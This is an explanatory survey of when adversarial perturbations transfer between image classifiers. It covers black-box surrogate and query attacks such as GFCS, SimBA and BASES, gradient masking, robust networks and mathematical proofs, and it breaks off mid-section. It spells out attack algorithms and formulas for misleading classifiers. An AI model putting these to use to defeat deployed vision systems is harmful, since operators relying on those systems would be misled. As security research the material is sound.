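# When Feature Transfer Between Neural Networks Fails

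## The question: do surrogate and victim networks share features?

Feature transfer, in research on attacks against neural networks, is the idea that two networks trained on the same task rely on the same patterns in their inputs, so a small change designed to mislead one will also mislead the other. Attackers depend on it when they cannot look inside the network they want to mislead (the victim) and must design the change on another network they have full access to (the surrogate). Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, found that such attacks work very well between common image networks, and asked when they would stop working.

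### How a small change alters a classification

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a number, called a class score, for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A neural network computes the scores in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called activations. The constants used in these computations, called weights, are set by a training algorithm. The algorithm compares the scores with the correct label, measures the mismatch as a single number, called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

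An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss. The input gradient gives the direction of that change. It contains one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers usually state the limit as a norm, which measures the size of the change, or perturbation. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value; a limit of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets each value move by about 8 of 256 brightness levels. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny one to all of them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real attackers poorly,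 but defend them because they let researchers define and measure vulnerability.

A toy example shows how small a change is enough to flip a classifier's label. Model A scores a greyscale picture of 100 pixels by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a certain cat picture scores +0.3. The loss for the label "cat" rises as the score falls, so the input gradient points towards darker values where the weight is positive and brighter values where it is negative. Moving every pixel by 0.05 in that direction lowers the score by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, to −0.2, which changes the label to "dog". The perturbation has an l-infinity norm of 0.05 and an l2 norm of 0.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift the score by only about 0.05.

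*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave this account of the weakness and named the step the fast gradient sign method. The method computes x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), where x is the picture, y its label, J the loss and ε the l-infinity limit. Large pictures are so easy to attack because the total effect grows with the number of pixels while the limit on each pixel stays the same. In the paper's well-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the step and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and bringing the picture back within the limit if a step exceeds it.

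Model A's perturbation can also be applied to a model B of the same kind, which scores the clean picture at +0.2. If B's weights agree in sign with A's on 80 pixels and disagree on 20, B's score falls by 60 × 0.005 = 0.3, so the perturbation transfers and B also classifies the picture as "dog". Gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two input gradients, is 0.6 here. If the weights agree on only 50 pixels, the cosine is 0 and the perturbation's effects on B cancel, leaving its score at +0.2, although a perturbation computed on B itself would still lower it to −0.3. Each model then has a weakness that the other lacks. Such a pair is mathematically possible, but it is much less clear whether training two networks on the same task ever produces one.

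### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, and can compute input gradients directly. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume it to find the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the victim's internals and can attack in two main ways.

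One is the query attack, in which the attacker sends inputs to the victim and works from the replies. NIST calls it score-based if the victim returns class scores and decision-based if it returns only the top label. With scores, an attacker can estimate the input gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the score changes. Lord and colleagues point out that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, and the usual version of the Inception-v3 network takes 268,203 values as input.

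The other is the transfer attack, in which the attacker computes perturbations on a surrogate, with white-box access to it, and submits the results to the victim. It needs no queries if a suitable surrogate is available. An attacker can also combine the two approaches, since a surrogate's gradient is a good first direction to try and a query shows whether it worked. GFCS, the attack that Lord and colleagues built, combines them this way.

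Any of these attacks can be untargeted, satisfied with any wrong class, or targeted, aiming at one chosen wrong class.

### From an observation to an assumption

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" and showed that such examples can transfer between networks. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained separate networks on each, so networks from different halves shared no training images. They then computed the smallest perturbations that misled a network from one half and tested the perturbed images on a network of the same design from the other half. The second network misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the error rate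 rose to 43%, while the rate for noise barely changed.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the observation to attack commercial services. They started with 100 digit images, had the victim label them, and trained a substitute model on the labels. They then altered the images in directions given by the substitute's gradients to make new, informative ones, which the victim also labelled. After 800 queries, perturbations computed on a simple substitute, with a large l-infinity limit of 0.3, misled a classifier hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time.

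Digits are an easy case. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested five networks against one another on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted perturbations from a single surrogate transferred at rates between 61% and 95%. Targeted perturbations almost never made another network predict the chosen class.

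Adversarial examples still transfer between newer models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports transfer among convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, and vision transformers, which process it as a sequence of patches. Transfer was strongest between models that had been adversarially trained, or trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Perturbations from similar surrogates reduced accuracy to 9.02% for adversarially trained convolutional victims and 11.95% for adversarially trained vision transformers.

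Lord and colleagues spelled out the assumption behind all this work, which is that different architectures trained on sufficiently similar problems should be vulnerable in similar ways at the same inputs. They argued that this is equivalent to the networks "learning similar feature responses to one another". They did not suppose that the assumption always holds, and wrote in closing that finding where it fails would amount to "identifying classes of networks that genuinely learn distinct responses from one another".

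In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested a stronger hypothesis, that any two models share adversarial examples if both are accurate and neither is robust. They built a task on which it is false, so exceptions exist in principle. It remains open whether exceptions also occur among networks that people actually train, and across whole classes of them.

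### What "different features" can mean

The word "feature" is ambiguous here because two networks can differ in their activations, input gradients or behaviour under perturbation, and a difference in one does not imply a difference in the others.

Activations are the easiest to compare, and similarity scores such as CKA compare them on ordinary inputs. But networks with different activations can have the same weaknesses, as *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows with a short proof. A network's output can be written as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of activations in a late layer and w is the list of weights that combine them. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing the activations with Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights with Qᵀw leaves the output unchanged for every input, including perturbed ones, because Q cancels. Every perturbation therefore transfers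 perfectly between the two networks, even though their activations may look nothing alike.

Separately trained networks never match that exactly, but there is a rough practical counterpart. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) found that perturbations computed on a neural network, VGG16, also reduced the accuracy of classifiers built on hand-designed summaries of edge directions. The experiment covered one dataset and one surrogate, without repeated runs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

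Attacks follow input gradients, which fully determined transfer in the toy classifier but do not in real networks. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular to one another, with cosines close to 0, yet most untargeted perturbations transferred. Part of the explanation is that a gradient describes a network's response at a single point, and the response changes as the picture moves away from it. Around one picture, Liu and colleagues found that the networks' decision boundaries, the edges of the regions where each still answered correctly, lay close together. Another part is that many perpendicular perturbations can mislead the same network. For one MNIST network, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of about 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations per image that misled it, of which about 25 also misled a second network. *Early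 Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) correctly states that strongly aligned adversarial directions imply transfer, but that transfer can also occur without alignment.

The last way two networks can share features is in behaviour, where a change that pushes one over its decision boundary also pushes the other over its own. Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart these boundaries are. Moving from an MNIST image in an adversarial direction, they reached the surrogate's boundary after 1.64 units of l2 distance on average, and the victim's boundary was only 0.32 away from it. A perturbation that overshoots slightly will usually cross both, which fits the jump that Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their perturbations. Behaviour is what matters for the question Lord and colleagues asked, and differences in activations or gradients are at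 most clues to it.

### Gradient masking

Even a model's behaviour is easy to misread. A model has masked gradients if its input gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples even though such examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) trace masking to operations without a usable derivative, randomness added when the model runs, and very long computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of those completely and one in part. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that developers can mask gradients by accident and then believe their model is robust.

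Papernot and colleagues observed the effect in a digit classifier that they had trained on adversarial examples with a limit of 0.15. At an attack limit of 0.4, perturbations computed from the model's own gradients succeeded 43.29% of the time, while perturbations from a substitute succeeded 71.25% of the time, even though an attacker who knows less should not do better. When they trained and attacked with a limit of 0.3, the two rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%, which looks like real resistance.

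In that case, gradient masking hid a weakness from a white-box attack, and a transfer attack revealed it. Masking can mislead a test for shared features when the *surrogate* has masked gradients, because the perturbations computed from them are poor and fail on the victim whatever it has learned. A careless tester could use query-based attacks to show that both models are fragile, find that gradient-based perturbations don't transfer, and conclude that the models rely on different features.

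Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of masking: single-step attacks beat iterative ones; black-box attacks beat white-box ones; attacks with no limit on perturbation size fall short of 100% success; random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none; and loosening the perturbation limit does not raise the success rate. The list is useful, but the absence of these symptoms proves little, since Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not capture every case.

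### A working test for distinct responses

Lord and colleagues did not say what evidence would show that two networks respond distinctly. The test below is specific to this report and is not standard in the field. Two models pass if they meet all five conditions.

1. Both are accurate on the same task. Transfer counts only on images that both classify correctly before any perturbation.
2. Each fails under small perturbations computed on itself, at the same limit that the transfer test uses. Without this condition a robust victim would pass merely because nothing works on it.
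3. Transfer fails in both directions, with untargeted perturbations doing little more damage than random noise of the same size. One direction is not enough: in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, 89% of perturbations transferred from ResNet-152 to GoogLeNet but only 61% the other way.
4. The failure survives stronger attacks and several surrogates. Liu and colleagues got targeted transfer of 0–4% from single surrogates, and 11–46% once they computed perturbations on four networks together and allowed somewhat more distortion. Anyone who had stopped at the single surrogates would have taken a weak attack for a difference between networks.
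5. Neither gradient masking nor mismatched preprocessing explains it. Many systems resize or denoise a picture before it reaches the network, and that step can wipe out a perturbation even if surrogate and victim are identical. The remedy of Athalye and colleagues is to run the preprocessing as normal during the attack and ignore it when computing the gradient, on the ground that its output is nearly the same picture.

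Accuracy and fragility can be established with a few measurements, but the absence of transfer is harder to establish. Carlini and colleagues, writing about defences, call this kind of claim a negative goal. One successful attack refutes it, while any number of failed attacks only makes it more plausible. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models, the data and other factors, so a single low rate is very weak evidence about what two networks have learned.

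## What a query-efficient surrogate attack shows about shared features

A surrogate reduces the number of queries an attacker needs only if it responds to changes in a picture much as the victim does. The number of queries still needed is therefore a rough measure of how much the two networks share. Lord and colleagues' attack, GFCS ("Gradient First, Coimage Second"), used a single surrogate to mislead ordinary ImageNet networks after a median of 4 to 18 queries. They concluded from this that the networks are "in an important sense, very similar to one another". But GFCS uses its surrogate in two ways, and one is better evidence for that conclusion than the other.

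### How GFCS works

GFCS builds on SimBA, a search that uses no surrogate, described by Guo, Gardner and colleagues in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). SimBA picks a direction at random from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, such as single pixel values or low-frequency wave patterns. It moves the picture a fixed distance in that direction and queries the victim. If the score for the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the step. If not, it tries the opposite direction. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, SimBA took a median of 944 queries with single pixels and 582 with low-frequency patterns.

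GFCS replaces the fixed directions with ones computed on a surrogate. Its loss is the victim's second-highest class score minus its highest, so the label changes when the loss rises above zero.

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient of the same score difference at the current picture, and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the picture 2 units of l2 distance along that direction, pull it back if the total perturbation exceeds the limit, and query the victim. Keep the step if the victim's loss rises; otherwise try the opposite direction.
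3. If neither direction works, repeat with another surrogate, if there is one.
4. If every surrogate's gradient fails, try random mixtures of a surrogate's class-score gradients, again in both directions, until one raises the victim's loss.
5. After any successful step, return to step 1 at the new picture.

The random mixtures come from Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, who call the method output-diversified sampling. The formula for one direction is

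d(x, s, w) = ∇ₓ(wᵀs(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(wᵀs(x))‖₂

where s(x) is the list of the surrogate's class scores for picture x, and w is a list of random weights between −1 and 1, one for each class. With three classes and weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9, the formula gives the direction that most quickly raises 0.5 times the first score, minus 0.2 times the second, plus 0.9 times the third. The gradient in step 1 is a special case, with a weight of 1 for the victim's second-ranked class, −1 for its top class and 0 for the rest.

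All these directions lie in the surrogate's coimage, the set of directions to which the network responds. Close to one picture, a network behaves roughly like a linear function, and the gradients of its class scores span the coimage, so the coimage has at most as many dimensions as there are classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. For Inception-v3, at least 267,203 of the 268,203 input dimensions therefore have no effect on the scores to first order.

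A successful step is little evidence of shared features by itself. Unless a direction is exactly perpendicular to the victim's gradient, a short enough step forward or backward along it must raise the loss. Guo and colleagues found that on a ResNet-50, stepping one way or the other lowered the correct class's probability for 73% of single-pixel directions and 98% of low-frequency ones. Any evidence of shared features has to come from how much each step raises the loss, which the query count reflects.

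### Results on ordinary networks

Lord and colleagues attacked three victim networks, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, using 2,000 pictures each that the victim classified correctly. They allowed 10,000 queries per picture. The l2 limit on the change was √(0.001 × the number of input values), or about 12.3 for the first two networks and 16.4 for Inception-v3. A change of that size, spread evenly, shifts each pixel value by about 8 of 256 brightness levels. The surrogate was either ResNet-152 alone or a set of four networks: VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2. They also ran the attack without the random mixtures to test how well the gradient works on its own.

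| Victim | Median queries, one surrogate | Success, one surrogate | Success, gradient only, one surrogate | Success, four surrogates | Success, gradient only, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.90% | 58.55% | 100% | 98.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% | 75.90% | 99.95% | 96.50% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.60% | 38.25% | 99.40% | 80.20% |

The low median query counts reflect the easier half of the pictures. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, removing the mixtures left the median unchanged because the gradient alone was enough for more than half of the pictures. The attack needed mixtures for the other 41% on VGG-16 and 24% on ResNet-50. When a picture needed both kinds of step, the attack typically used about ten times as many queries on mixtures as on gradients. On Inception-v3, the gradient alone failed on most pictures.

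Those failures don't necessarily mean that the networks respond differently. With one surrogate and no mixtures, the attack gets stuck as soon as both directions fail at one point. This can happen even when the two gradients partly agree, because a step of 2 units is about a sixth of the limit and the loss may curve within that distance. Once the perturbation has reached the limit, pulling it back within bounds can also cancel the gain. Four surrogates give the attack more directions to try, which explains at least some of the rise in gradient-only success.

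The order of difficulty among the victims suggests that related networks share more features. ResNet-50 was the easiest victim for ResNet-152, which is from the same family. The set of four surrogates includes a VGG and a ResNet but no Inception network. Inception-v3 remained the hardest victim for that set, although its median fell from 18 to 9. Three victims are too few to separate the effect of family from that of their other differences.

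The random mixtures also work well without the gradient. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and the same step length, they needed a median of 15 queries on VGG-16, 11 on ResNet-50 and 36 on Inception-v3, and succeeded on at least 98.5% of pictures. Trying the gradient first therefore cut the median by a factor of two to three. The step length had a larger effect. With steps of 0.2, the default that Tashiro and colleagues had used, the medians were 117, 91.5 and 275. Query counts from attacks with different step lengths are therefore weak evidence of how much their surrogates share with the victim.

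Targeted attacks relied more on the mixtures. Lord and colleagues chose a wrong class at random for each of 1,000 pictures and used the four surrogates. The gradient alone was enough for a large minority of the pictures, but most needed the mixtures at least once. This is consistent with the weak targeted transfer that Liu and colleagues saw in 2016. The changes that weaken the correct class can be similar in two networks even when the changes that produce one particular wrong class are much less similar.

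GFCS also beat its competitors with an l2 limit of 5.0, less than half the original limit for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, though with one surrogate it failed slightly more often than some competitors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a 20-layer ResNet worked well as the surrogate for a 110-layer one.

### What the random mixtures prove

A simple calculation shows how little two networks need to share for the mixtures to help. Take Inception-v3 as the victim, and let ρ be the share of its gradient's squared length that lies inside the surrogate's coimage. A direction drawn uniformly from the whole input space has an expected squared cosine of 1/268,203 with the victim's gradient. A direction drawn uniformly from a coimage of 1,000 dimensions has an expected squared cosine of ρ/1,000. The coimage is the better place to search if

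ρ/1,000 > 1/268,203, or ρ > 0.37%.

This threshold is also the chance level, because a random set of 1,000 perpendicular directions contains on average 0.37% of the squared length of any gradient. Any higher share therefore helps. If ρ is 5%, a typical mixture moves the picture 3.7 times as far along the victim's gradient as a typical random direction does, even though 95% of the gradient's squared length lies outside the surrogate's coimage. If the coimage contains the whole gradient, the factor is about 16. An attack may therefore succeed through the mixtures even when the surrogate misses nearly everything the victim responds to.

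The calculation is idealised because output-diversified sampling favours the directions in the coimage that change the surrogate's scores most, rather than drawing evenly from the coimage. It therefore does better than calculated if the victim is sensitive to the same directions.

Two experiments by Tashiro and colleagues help locate the overlap. In the first, they replaced the trained surrogate with networks with random weights. These networks also have small coimages, but their mixtures no longer produced varied changes in the victim's scores. A small search space is therefore not enough to produce those changes, and the overlap depends on what the surrogate has learned.

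They then trained five surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that did not include the classes of the attacked pictures. Untargeted attacks with these surrogates took 491 queries on average, compared with 909 for low-frequency SimBA and 242 with surrogates trained on all the classes. In targeted attacks, the surrogates saved almost no queries, with 6,925 against 7,114 for SimBA. Much of the mixtures' usefulness in untargeted attacks seems to come from general knowledge of photographs, which a network can acquire without learning the attacked classes. This is a much looser form of feature sharing than two networks finding similar solutions to the same task.

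### What a handful of queries proves

A median of 4 queries is harder to explain without shared features. ResNet-50 takes 150,528 input values, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with its gradient. Four steps of 2 units in such directions would move the picture only about 0.02 units along the gradient. Half the pictures would have to lie within about 0.02 units of the decision boundary for their labels to change. SimBA with single pixels, whose steps are a tenth as long, would then need only about 40 steps. Its median was 944 queries, so the surrogate's gradient must be much better aligned with ResNet-50's gradient than a random direction is.

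The surrogate's gradient needn't be very close to the victim's. In a separate attack on a ResNet-50, Tashiro and colleagues found adversarial examples at a median distance of only 0.57 units from the original pictures, so for a typical picture the boundary is no further away than that. Four steps cover 8 units, and to first order they reach a boundary 0.57 units away if their average cosine with the victim's gradient is about 0.07. That is 27 times the typical value for a random direction, but most people would call two gradients with a cosine of 0.07 unrelated. The estimate combines two experiments and ignores curvature, so it gives only the order of magnitude. It helps explain why Liu and colleagues found both almost perpendicular gradients and high transfer in the same networks. Ordinary image networks are so fragile that attacks can transfer between them even when their gradients agree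 only slightly.

Lord and colleagues tested whether the query counts are low only because every image network is sensitive to the same general patterns on every picture, and a surrogate supplies those patterns. They collected class-score gradients from a sample of pictures, extracted the most common directions among them and ran SimBA along those directions on all pictures. This search was faster than one using single pixels but no faster than one using low-frequency patterns. GFCS, which computes new gradients for each picture, was far more efficient than all three. Most of the advantage therefore comes from what the surrogate has learned about the particular picture, and this is the best evidence in the paper that the networks share features in a strong sense.

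An independent test gave similar results. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) ran GFCS against VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50. They used 20 surrogates, an l-infinity limit of 16 brightness levels and at most 500 queries. Untargeted attacks succeeded on at least 99.7% of pictures after an average of 14 to 16 queries. Targeted attacks succeeded on 89.1% to 95.2% of pictures after an average of 76 to 101 queries.

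Their own attack, BASES, computes a perturbation on all the surrogates together and uses the victim's responses only to adjust each surrogate's weight. It searches 20 dimensions instead of a coimage of up to 1,000, yet it succeeded in 95.9% to 99.7% of targeted attacks with an average of at most 3 queries. A search this narrow can work only if some combination of the surrogates already responds much like the victim. However, the surrogates included close relatives of all three victims, such as VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19, so the result is weaker evidence about networks of unrelated design.

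### When a difference in resolution looks like a difference in features

Some of the trouble with Inception-v3 in earlier work came from input size rather than from what the networks had learned. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, while most of the usual surrogates expect 224 by 224. Many networks accept the larger image without an error because a pooling layer near the end averages its input down to a fixed size. But objects then appear a third larger to the surrogate than at its normal resolution, so its gradient is computed for an image at the wrong scale.

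Lord and colleagues found this mistake in the published code of some competing attacks. They corrected it by adding a step before the surrogate that shrinks the image to 224 by 224 by interpolation. Interpolation is differentiable, so the gradient passes back through this step to the victim's resolution. They made the same correction to the competing attacks.

Anyone who left this step out could easily mistake the resulting low transfer rate for a difference in learned features. Lord and colleagues did not report how much the mismatch alone lowers the transfer rate, and the correction may not remove the whole effect. Shrinking the picture removes detail that can affect the victim's output but never reaches the surrogate. Inception-v3 remained the hardest of the three victims to attack after the correction, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of this lost detail from differences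 in design or training.

### What the original experiments could not reach

All the surrogates and victims in these GFCS experiments were convolutional networks, and within each experiment they were trained on the same image dataset. Shared training data is an obvious reason for shared features, so the results support a claim about only a fairly narrow group of models.

GFCS also uses the victim's class scores, which a plain transfer attack doesn't have, so its success rate is not a transfer rate. The scores let GFCS choose which class to aim for and discard steps that don't help. They also let it benefit when a step *against* the surrogate's gradient raises the victim's loss, even though the two networks disagree in that case. The published breakdown separates gradient queries from mixture queries, but not steps along the gradient from steps against it.

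Surrogates remain useful when the victim returns only a label. Tashiro and colleagues added their mixtures to an attack that starts from a misclassified image and gradually moves it towards the original. After 5,000 queries, the median perturbation was 0.98 units with the mixtures and 11.46 without them. The benefit is therefore unlikely to come only from seeing the victim's scores. However, the experiment tested the mixtures, so it provides evidence only about weak sharing.

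### Transformers and robust victims

Later work tested methods closely related to GFCS on a wider range of victims. Cai and colleagues used BASES to prepare a sequence of targeted perturbations, with VGG-19 as a stand-in victim, and tried them in order on six other networks that returned only labels. The success rate reached nearly 100% on five of them, all convolutional. On the sixth, a vision transformer called ViT-L-16, it rose from 18% with the first perturbation to 63% after the last.

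The transformer is clearly harder to attack this way, but the test, which covered 100 pictures, favoured the other victims. Only one of the 20 surrogates was a transformer, and the replies that shaped the sequence came from a convolutional network. If the networks responded in distinct ways, a targeted attack under these conditions would succeed far less than 63% of the time.

Training made a larger difference than architecture. Lord and colleagues tested one hardened victim, an Inception-v3 trained on single-step adversarial examples, and GFCS defeated it more efficiently than the other attacks. But that network was known to be vulnerable to multi-step white-box attacks, so it was a poor test of how well GFCS works against robust victims.

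Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran BASES on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with an l-infinity limit of 4/255 and ten ordinary surrogates. It succeeded on 81.08% of pictures against an ordinary ResNet-50 and on 2.83% against an adversarially trained one. Quadrupling the number of queries did not close the gap. The success rate was 1.26% against a robust Swin-L, a large transformer, and 1.16% against a robust convolutional network of similar size, so architecture made little difference between these two robust networks.

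Robust networks have fewer weaknesses for any attack to find, but this explains only part of the drop. A standard suite of white-box attacks succeeded on 43.84% of pictures against the robust ResNet-50 and 25.98% against Swin-L. Square, a query attack without a surrogate, succeeded on 16.05% and 8.65%. Within the same limit, both victims therefore had many weaknesses that the ordinary surrogates failed to reveal. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES robust surrogates instead, its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

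An earlier experiment by Tashiro and colleagues had found the same pattern in the random mixtures. Against an adversarially trained ResNeXt-101, low-frequency SimBA succeeded on 89.0% of pictures with an average of 2,824 queries. With mixtures from an ordinary ResNet-50, success fell to 80.0% and the average rose to 4,337. With mixtures from a robust ResNet-152, success was 98.0% and the average was 1,066. The ordinary surrogate was therefore worse than no surrogate. This is also theoretically possible in the related search that Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*. It could have happened here even if the overlap was no lower than the 0.37% expected by chance, because low-frequency patterns are a better starting point than uniformly random directions.

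Djilani and colleagues tested one defended victim that combined a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second among the robust models on a public leaderboard for white-box attacks, yet BASES and several transfer attacks did better against it than against much simpler adversarially trained networks. They suggest that the ordinary component explains this, because it shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogates.

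Ordinary and robust networks are the most promising candidates so far for distinct responses, but they don't meet the requirement that transfer be weak in both directions. With robust surrogates, BASES succeeded on only 17.94% of pictures against the ordinary ResNet-50, down from 81.08% with ordinary surrogates. TREMBA, another attack, trains a network on the surrogates to generate perturbations, then uses the victim's replies to search among them. It still reached 67.54% with robust surrogates. A robust network therefore contains enough information about an ordinary one to mislead it on most pictures, even though ordinary networks are of little use for attacking a robust one.

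## Proofs and constructed counterexamples

Query attacks measure how much particular networks share. They can't show whether any two accurate but fragile models must share their weaknesses. Mathematical analysis can settle this for sufficiently simple models. Some pairs share a weakness because the data make it unavoidable, but at least one constructed pair has no weakness in common.

### Many directions mislead the same model

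Transfer would be a remarkable coincidence if only one direction misled each model at a given picture. Tramèr and colleagues proved in 2017 that a fragile model has many such directions. Let α be the rise in loss needed to change the label, divided by the rise from a full-size step along the input gradient. If the loss is roughly linear near the picture, a full-size perturbation misleads the model when its cosine with the gradient is at least α. The lemma gives the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that can all meet this requirement:

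k = 1/α², rounded down,

or the number of input values, if that is smaller.

The proof follows almost directly from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared cosines between a gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so k directions with cosines of at least α require kα² ≤ 1. The maximum k can be reached by rotating k perpendicular directions together until the gradient is equally close to all of them, which gives each a cosine of 1/√k. If a full-size step along the gradient raises the loss ten times as much as necessary, α is 0.1, and 100 perpendicular directions can each raise the loss enough.

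Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions on a fully connected MNIST network, which corresponds to an α of about 0.15. Their l2 limit of 5 was generous, since a perturbation of that size, spread evenly, shifts each of the 784 pixels by 18% of the brightness range. Random perturbations in the span of these directions misled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89%.

Two convolutional networks had fewer misleading directions in common. Of about 15 perpendicular directions that misled the surrogate, only about 2 also misled the victim. Random perturbations from the space spanned by the perpendicular directions still misled the victim 63% of the time, probably because a mixture of these directions can lie closer to the gradient than any single one.

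Tramèr and colleagues found that the decision boundaries of the MNIST models also lay close together in directions unrelated to attacks. They moved pictures towards the nearest picture of another class and towards random inputs. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the picture to the boundary. Transfer therefore looks like a by-product of the models having generally similar boundaries. The gaps were much larger for perturbations from a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier. The researchers attributed this exception to how their version handled multiple classes.

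Adversarial training of the victim roughly doubled the gap in the adversarial direction, to 0.63 units. A perturbation of about 2.3 units, well within the limit of 5, would typically still cross both boundaries. The robust ImageNet networks that Djilani and colleagues attacked in 2024 resisted attacks from ordinary surrogates far better, so this result does not extend to adversarial training in general.

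### When the data force a shared weakness

A short argument shows that transfer has to happen for linear models, which measurements on a few models can't show. Suppose two equally common classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a model has score f(x) = w · x + b. The margin y·f(x) is positive when the model is right. Let δ be half the difference between the average picture of class +1 and the average picture of class −1. The average margin over the data is then w · δ. Moving every picture by δ towards the opposite class lowers every margin by w · δ, so the average margin falls to zero and the model gets at least some pictures wrong. This holds for every accurate linear model, and the attacker needs only the class averages, not a surrogate.

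Tramèr and colleagues extended the argument to any model of the form f(x) = w · φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is a list of features computed from the picture. This includes neural networks, with φ standing for every layer but the last. Let δ_φ be half the difference between the class averages of the features. The shift in the picture changes the features by some multiple a of δ_φ, plus a sideways part of relative size |b′|. The average margin falls to zero or below if

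average of (−y·a) ≥ 1 + (average of |b′|) · √(1 − Δ²)/Δ,

where Δ is the cosine between w and δ_φ. The published theorem has 1 − Δ in place of √(1 − Δ²), which understates how much the sideways part can help the model. Either way, the shift transfers if the features preserve its direction well enough. The theorem guarantees only that the model fails with non-zero probability, so it does not predict a transfer rate.

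In tests on models that distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, a shift with an l2 length of 4 reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, which can also multiply pairs of pixels, and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. All three models met the theorem's condition. The accuracy of a convolutional network that did not meet it fell only from 99.9% to 76%. The altered digits remained easy to read, although some had a faint trace of the other digit. On a malware dataset, changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

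Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved a related result without class averages. Among all linear models that classify a training set perfectly, one leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest example. Its weight vector, w*, is a sum of training examples with coefficients αᵢyᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and the coefficients add up to zero. For any other perfect linear model with weights w and smallest margin γ, it follows that

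w · w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0.

A step against w* therefore lowers the margin of every such model at every training example in class +1, and a step along w* does the same for class −1. Any two linear models that fit the same data share this direction. An attacker who follows one model's gradient may still not find it, and Charles and colleagues give an example of two linear models whose gradients don't transfer to each other.

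Shared directions also exist for some two-layer neural networks, but the proof sets no limit on the size of the step. The line from a training example of one class to an example of the other always works as a shared direction. A step that long may turn one picture into another, so the proof does not show that small perturbations transfer.

Their results also suggest that transfer can work better in one direction than the other. They constructed a dataset on which the direction w* misleads linear models but not a certain two-layer network that classifies the data correctly. In an experiment with 50 support vector machines and 50 neural networks trained on random parts of MNIST, perturbations from the networks misled the support vector machines much more often than random noise did. Perturbations from the support vector machines misled the networks only slightly more often than noise did. A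 simple surrogate can therefore fail on a complex victim even though the complex model would be a useful surrogate for the simple one.

### A pair of models that share no perturbations

To show that accurate but fragile models don't have to share adversarial examples, Tramèr and colleagues added a pattern to the data that only one of two models could use.

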